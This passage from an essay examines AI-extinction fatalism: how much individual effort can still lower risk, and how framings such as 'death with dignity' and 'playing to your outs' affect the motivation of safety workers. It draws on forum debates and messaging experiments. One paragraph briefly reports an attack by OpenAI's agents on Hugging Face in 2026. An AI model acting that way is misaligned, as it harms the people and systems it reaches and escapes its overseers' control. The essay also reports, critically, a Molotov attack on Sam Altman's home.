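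An estimate like this is an average over possible situations, so it only sets an upper limit on how much a push can help. If P(doom) is 20%, a push of a hundredth of a bit can lower it by up to 0.11 percentage points. But if someone's 20% is the chance that we are already on Garfinkel's waterfall, and they think we are certain to be safe otherwise, the same push doesn't lower it at all. Published estimates rarely include enough detail to tell which kind of belief lies behind them.

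Even the people with the highest estimates of AI doom leave some room for survival. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they are "not saying there's no possibility of miracles". Their forecast also assumes that governments don't intervene, and as of late 2026 it is an open political question whether they will. Governments haven't agreed to a halt, but some leaders and employees of AI companies are asking them for limits. It would be strange to be certain that none of this can affect the outcome.

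Even a small credence in worlds between certain doom and certain safety leaves room to help. Someone might split 95% of their credence between those two extremes and give the other 5% to a world with even odds. Improving the odds in that world by a hundredth of a bit would still raise the overall chance of survival by about 0.009 percentage points, or about 700,000 expected lives. A single newcomer would probably contribute far less, and the gain would be proportionally smaller.

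### When there may be little time

A newcomer could accept all this and still expect to arrive too late. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that someone builds superintelligence within a year. Someone who retrains for a year then has about a two-in-three chance of finishing in time. If the risk stays the same in the second year, the chance for someone who retrains for two years is four in nine, or 44%, which is poor for a career plan but far from zero.

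On these assumptions, spending a year training before starting work cuts a person's expected working time by a third, so the training is worth it if it makes them more than one and a half times as useful. The same reasoning favors work that produces results quickly. A three-month project has a 90% chance of finishing before superintelligence arrives, while a five-year project has a 13% chance, so the longer project has to be about seven times as valuable to be the better choice.

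The deadline for helping may come before superintelligence arrives, because companies might make the decisive choices earlier or AI might take over most of the research before a trainee is ready. But longer timelines probably also bring better odds of survival, because people can use the time to work on the problem. If so, people are most likely to finish retraining in the scenarios where it does the most good.

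Some useful work needs much less preparation. *AI safety landscape and strategic gap* argues that much current safety work would help most if transformative AI were more than 15 years away, although forecasts give it a 25–75% chance of arriving within five. It also argues that people undervalue nontechnical work suited to short timelines, such as drafting clauses that require tests for dangerous capabilities before a model's release, or briefing legislators and regulators. A lawyer or a former legislative aide could start on this almost immediately. Such work also partly avoids the problem that researchers have to solve some technical questions in sequence, since a law that gives researchers more time doesn't have to wait for them to solve alignment.

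### Effort that does harm

The argument that uncertainty leaves room to help assumes that a newcomer's project would do good, but it could also make things worse. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* lists "ill-advised counterproductive things" among the risks of reacting to news about AI doom. Safety research can make AI more useful and so speed up its development, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. A commenter on *Have we already lost?* suggests that working with the leading companies may increase a person's influence without letting them predict whether that influence will be good or bad.

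Advocacy has the same problem. Another reader objected to the series author's description of the US administration as stupid and corrupt, arguing that nobody can solve a national problem while half the voters think they are hated. A commenter on the hopeful installment warned of violence, citing a Molotov cocktail attack on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which could turn the public against AI safety even if the attackers had almost no connection to it.

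Suppose a project has a 60% chance of adding 0.01 bits and a 40% chance of subtracting the same amount. Its expected contribution is 0.002 bits, so for the person with two possible worlds its value falls from 0.035 percentage points to 0.007. If the harm would be twice as large as the benefit, the project only breaks even at a two-in-three chance of helping, and at that point a careful person should do something else.

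This is a serious objection to rushing in, but a fatalist can't use it because, like the argument about the rock climber, it assumes that actions change the odds. Even talking a clumsy newcomer out of a bad project raises the odds of a good outcome. People who can't tell whether a plan would help can look for work whose effects are easier to judge. For instance, rerunning another team's safety test to check the result is less likely to backfire than founding a company to build safer AI, and takes much less time.

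## How each framing affects motivation

People doing useful work on AI safety have to keep at it, perhaps for years and without visible results. Much of the argument over Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post is about whether people who believe his forecast will keep working rather than whether it is accurate, but people often confuse the two questions. How a forecast makes people feel isn't evidence of its accuracy. If the chance of survival is 1%, a researcher who thinks it is 40% may work longer hours than a colleague who knows the true figure, though perhaps on the wrong project.

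### A goal people can reach

Yudkowsky's proposal assumes that people lose heart when nothing they do seems to bring them closer to what they want. He advised readers not to invest all their emotion in "a reward you probably won't get", and offered dignity points as a reward they could earn however unlikely survival was.

In the years when survival had looked more likely, he had partly burned himself out. He wrote that he had done this deliberately, had never meant to keep up the pace forever, and did not regret it. By 2022 he was taking some time off and thought he could be kinder to himself.

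Yudkowsky's own case suggests a limit to what dignity points can do. Raising the log odds of survival by one bit earns the same dignity whether the chance starts at 0.1% or 50%, so someone who cared only about dignity would have had no reason except tiredness to ease off as the odds fell. But Yudkowsky gave another reason for easing off: effort matters most where the curve of survival is steep. He used probability to decide how hard to work, and dignity to keep himself from stopping altogether.

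Yudkowsky's critics thought that a goal centered on dying would drain people's motivation anyway. The commenter AI_WAIFU rejected the post with an expletive and wrote that, whatever the odds, trying to "help humanity die with dignity" was emotionally the same as giving up. AI_WAIFU wanted a "catgirl volcano lair" and did not expect to fight nearly as hard for dignity. Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague, took this as a disagreement about psychology rather than about the chance of doom. He thought Yudkowsky was trying to keep people in touch with reality, while AI_WAIFU was trying to keep them motivated.

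Other readers found the post energizing. One concluded from the post and a technical report with an unworkable strategy that nobody knew what to do, and so decided to try to solve alignment. This reader had set aside four days to think about the problem and expected it to remain a hobby because there were no organizations in Europe to join. At least two others said they had reacted the same way. Another reader found the thought of dying soon more motivating than a well-paid job, but would "probably go into art or something" if the chance of success turned out to be literally zero.

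The post brought one reader to tears. This reader asked how to cope and guessed that such thoughts were hurting 10–40% of AI researchers "pretty badly", while admitting to not knowing much about them. A climate activist replied that depression had left people in the climate movement unable to act. The activist said organizers had responded by treating burnout as a problem to solve, with training and regular discussion of which tasks people could sustain, and that this was working and had not required optimism.

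People with strong reactions are more likely to comment on a forum post, and someone who quietly gave up has little reason to return and say so. The comments show that the post inspired some readers and distressed others, but not how many of each there were. The proportions matter because if one reader in ten doubles their effort and one in five halves it, the gains and losses cancel out. The result also depends on who those readers are, since losing an experienced researcher may outweigh gaining a hobbyist.

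### Playing to one's outs

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), Jeffrey Ladish kept Yudkowsky's strategy but changed the metaphor. "Dying with dignity" made him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting, and when he searched for the phrase online, the first results were about patients ending their own lives. He preferred "playing to your outs", a phrase from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. An out is an unlikely event that would still let a losing player win, such as drawing a particular card. A player who is far behind will almost always lose by merely trying to limit the damage, so a good player works out which cards could still win the game and plans for one of them to turn up.

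Suppose a player will lose next turn unless they draw one of two cards, and 40 cards remain in the deck. The chance is only 5%, but a move that wins if they draw one of those cards is better than a safer-looking move that never wins. The player can know the odds and still concentrate on the game. Ladish thought people could face the odds of AI doom in the same way without giving up hope, and said that thinking about a glorious future helped him get up in the morning.

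Ladish also reported that a leading alignment researcher had just told him their motivation had "taken a hit" from Yudkowsky's constant talk of how every plan would fail. Ladish was fairly sure this was a real problem but unsure how large it was. The report is secondhand and concerns one person, who was complaining about Yudkowsky's criticism of plans rather than the word "dignity". Ladish was very confident that the image Yudkowsky used was bad for him personally, but not that his own image would suit people in general.

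Commenters mainly objected that card players can work out their outs, the cards that would let them win, while in life nobody knows them all. One suggested that anyone who adopts the image should first imagine someone screaming this at them until they have fully absorbed it. Suppose, for example, that the deck contains six winning cards but the player has noticed only two. A careful move that keeps all six useful wins 15% of the time, while a drastic move that works only with the two known cards wins 5% of the time. The player thinks both moves have a 5% chance, so they see no reason to prefer the careful one.

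Ladish agreed that outs are hard to find, but thought anyone trying to earn dignity points faced the same difficulty. He knew of no outs himself, and was working on things an out might require while hoping somebody would find one. He thought the larger danger was that Yudkowsky's image would discourage people from trying to make good plans. His reply is fair if people spend most of their time searching for outs, as he recommended, but it doesn't help someone who has mistaken a bad plan for an out.

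Another commenter doubted that the image would work for a large group, because a hundred people each playing to their own outs would get in one another's way, and suspected that readers liked the phrase mainly because it was less depressing. A defender of Yudkowsky's version argued that it at least helps people choose, since they can often tell which of two plans is more dignified even when both seem to leave the chance of survival at 0%. A framing therefore has to direct people toward work that helps as well as keep them busy.

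The commenter who had raised the main objection added that harmful plans are much easier to devise than helpful ones. The commenter thought Ladish's post would probably do most readers good, but that a few bad reactions might outweigh that benefit. Ladish had already written that most violent plans are stupid and unlikely to work, and he now replied that people drawn to them tend to be bad at carrying them out. His example was the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, but its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway still killed more than a dozen people.

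On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Lozano and Oyekanmi's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that the 20-year-old accused had written about "our impending extinction". According to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), he was carrying the document when police arrested him, and it also expressed opposition to AI executives. Nobody was hurt, and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder (Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman*, 2026).

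One case can't show that a framing caused an attack. The essay *On AI Doom* (2026) points out that the man's beliefs were not far from those of many leading figures in AI, and quotes Altman's own 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. Believing that extinction is likely is not enough to make someone violent. The attack also isn't an obvious case of fatalism, since a person who thought nothing could change the outcome would have little reason to attack anyone, except perhaps revenge.

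### Advice for people who expect the worst

Ruby Bloom published *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* (2022) less than two weeks after Yudkowsky's post, when alarmed readers were changing careers and calling for emergency measures. Bloom was inclined to agree with Yudkowsky, but told readers to work out their own estimates before adopting anyone else's. Bloom also advised them to be gentle with themselves and patient about contributing, since even people who expected powerful AI soonest were thinking in years rather than weeks, and warned against unilateral political action that could not be undone.

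One reader complained of feeling pressured to quit work and borrow money for an advanced degree in machine learning, though they couldn't judge whether the pessimists were right. Others replied that grants could pay for training and that plenty of useful jobs didn't require such a degree. For this reader, practical information may have been more useful than a gloomier or more hopeful framing.

Three years later, in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), Bloom still stood by this advice but no longer thought it was enough for someone who expects to lose everyone they love. Bloom, by then a parent, recommended accepting fear and grief as survivable, without accepting the situation that causes them. Bloom advised against seeking comfort in false beliefs or never thinking about the danger, and encouraged people to keep enjoying meals, music and time with their families, partly because exhausted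 people work badly. Bloom put the chance of a good outcome at perhaps 3% or 5% and described useful work as "creating space for miracles", which resembles Yudkowsky's advice to be ready for good news.

Bloom also described how feelings can distort a person's estimate of the odds. Expecting doom can make people depressed, and depression makes their predictions even gloomier. Certainty can also be a relief, because people who are already sure of the worst no longer have to live with uncertainty, and bad news hurts them less. If Bloom is right, this relief may help explain why some people are more confident of doom than the evidence allows.

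Telling people that nobody knows the odds may not motivate them, since uncertainty can be hard to bear. A content writer who began reading about AI risk around the time the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google compared the conflicting forecasts to diagnoses from about 30 doctors. Despite this disagreement, she felt paralyzed because she thought she had nothing to contribute, and she was struggling to save money or look for a job she liked. One person replied that a content writer who tried to understand the field and explained it while learning would already be doing something valuable. This reply addressed her fatalism more directly than a better estimate of the odds would have.

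Mowshowitz thinks catastrophe is very likely but tells people to keep living a normal life. He advises them to save money, have children if they want them, and avoid debts they don't expect to repay. A normal future might still happen, and someone who is exhausted or broke can't do much if they later get a chance to help. He expects living only for the present to feel empty after a few months or a year.

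Soares has made the opposite choice about retirement savings. Mowshowitz answers that savings also let people influence events, and that Americans can empty a retirement account in an emergency by paying a 10% penalty plus tax. He is also more forgiving than Bloom of people who put the danger out of their minds. He thinks that doing so means missing opportunities but is far from the worst reaction. Bloom chooses to think about the danger, even if this causes some personal harm, because most people hardly do.

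*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes how someone at an AI safety organization reacted to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in 2026. The writer had found a list of Yudkowsky's arguments intellectually convincing in 2022 but hadn't done much about it. The attack made the danger feel real. The writer was frightened but also calmer, because belief and feeling now agreed. The writer also became more confident that the work was worthwhile, and concluded that "we're not too late."

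*Alone again facing the possibility of AI takeover*, which also followed the Hugging Face attack, has a much lonelier tone. Its author describes watching people walk around as usual and feeling like "screaming into the void". A commenter replied that surveys showed growing public concern and that speaking plainly might persuade more people to act. The author was not resigned either, and hoped that companies, governments and more individuals would act in time. Both authors were already part of the community when they wrote, so their accounts are little help in understanding people who read the same news and disengaged.

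### What experiments have found

Researchers can avoid some of this self-selection by assigning messages at random. Johanna Roniger did this for her Oxford master's dissertation, which she summarized in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*. She divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article about catastrophic risks from AI. One article covered only the risks, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control.

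The fearful article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Of its readers, 9% rated the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. The fearful article also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal regulator. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three could be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article were also more likely to think regulation would work, which seemed to explain part of its effect. Both the fearful and the hopeful articles made people slightly more willing to look for information or start a conversation about the risks.

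In this experiment, hope came from reading that people were making progress against the risk. Fatalists don't believe that action can work, so the result gives some support to telling people what they can do. But Roniger measured what people intended to do, not what they did, and she warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also wrote the articles herself and acknowledged, in a reply to a reader, that they differed in more than their emotional tone.

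Talk of extinction did less well in a test by campaigners. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages from a pool of 18 and asked them to choose the most and least compelling in each set. They wanted to find which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last overall. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people dismiss reminders of death to defend themselves, and respond more readily to dangers they can connect with their own lives.

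This method measures only relative appeal. One theme has to come last even if all of them make people more willing to act, so the result does not show that messages about extinction discourage anyone. The researchers ran the test in October 2025, almost a year before the online panic that introduced millions of people to estimates of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues add that people already in AI safety seem unusual, because warnings of mortal danger moved many of them to act. If so, a message that recruits researchers may fail with the public, and vice versa.

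Other studies measured beliefs rather than effort. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment with 1,794 people in which stories about identifiable victims raised concern more than statistics did. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a Harvard discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Afterwards, their median estimate of the risk was 70%, and 96% agreed that reducing it should be a global priority. They evidently did not treat a high risk as a reason to do nothing. But they had chosen to attend, the survey asked about the risk if AI development continued unimpeded, and agreeing that something should be a priority takes no effort.

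Climate researchers have run much larger experiments. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) describes one in 63 countries. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, a paper on the data, reports that 258 researchers tested 11 expert-proposed interventions and collected answers from 59,508 eligible participants between July 2022 and July 2023. Gloomy messages affected people's willingness to share information differently from their willingness to do something that took effort. How widely people share a warning about AI may therefore be a poor guide to how much work it inspires.

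An emotional or popular message may also have no effect. In an experiment with 1,654 parents, *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) compared a factual climate report with letters from an imagined person in the future, in some cases the parent's own child. The letters did not increase support for climate policies or willingness to donate. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) reports that giving people feedback on their carbon footprints, a method major environmental agencies promote, did not change their behavior.

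These results apply only partly to AI. Climate change and AI risk are both global problems that can make one person feel powerless. But someone can donate to a climate charity in a minute, while a would-be safety researcher may need to retrain and then persist through years of failed experiments. Climate change is also much more familiar to most people, so one more message about it may have less effect than a first message about AI risk.

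None of these experiments gave different framings to people working on AI safety and then followed how long they stayed in the field or what they achieved. In 2022, Bensinger advised trying several framings and keeping whichever works, because people differ and each is "the world's leading expert" on themselves. Someone who does this can compare what they finish in a month under each framing, since a framing that feels better may not lead them to do more work. They should also check whether their estimate of the odds has changed without new evidence.
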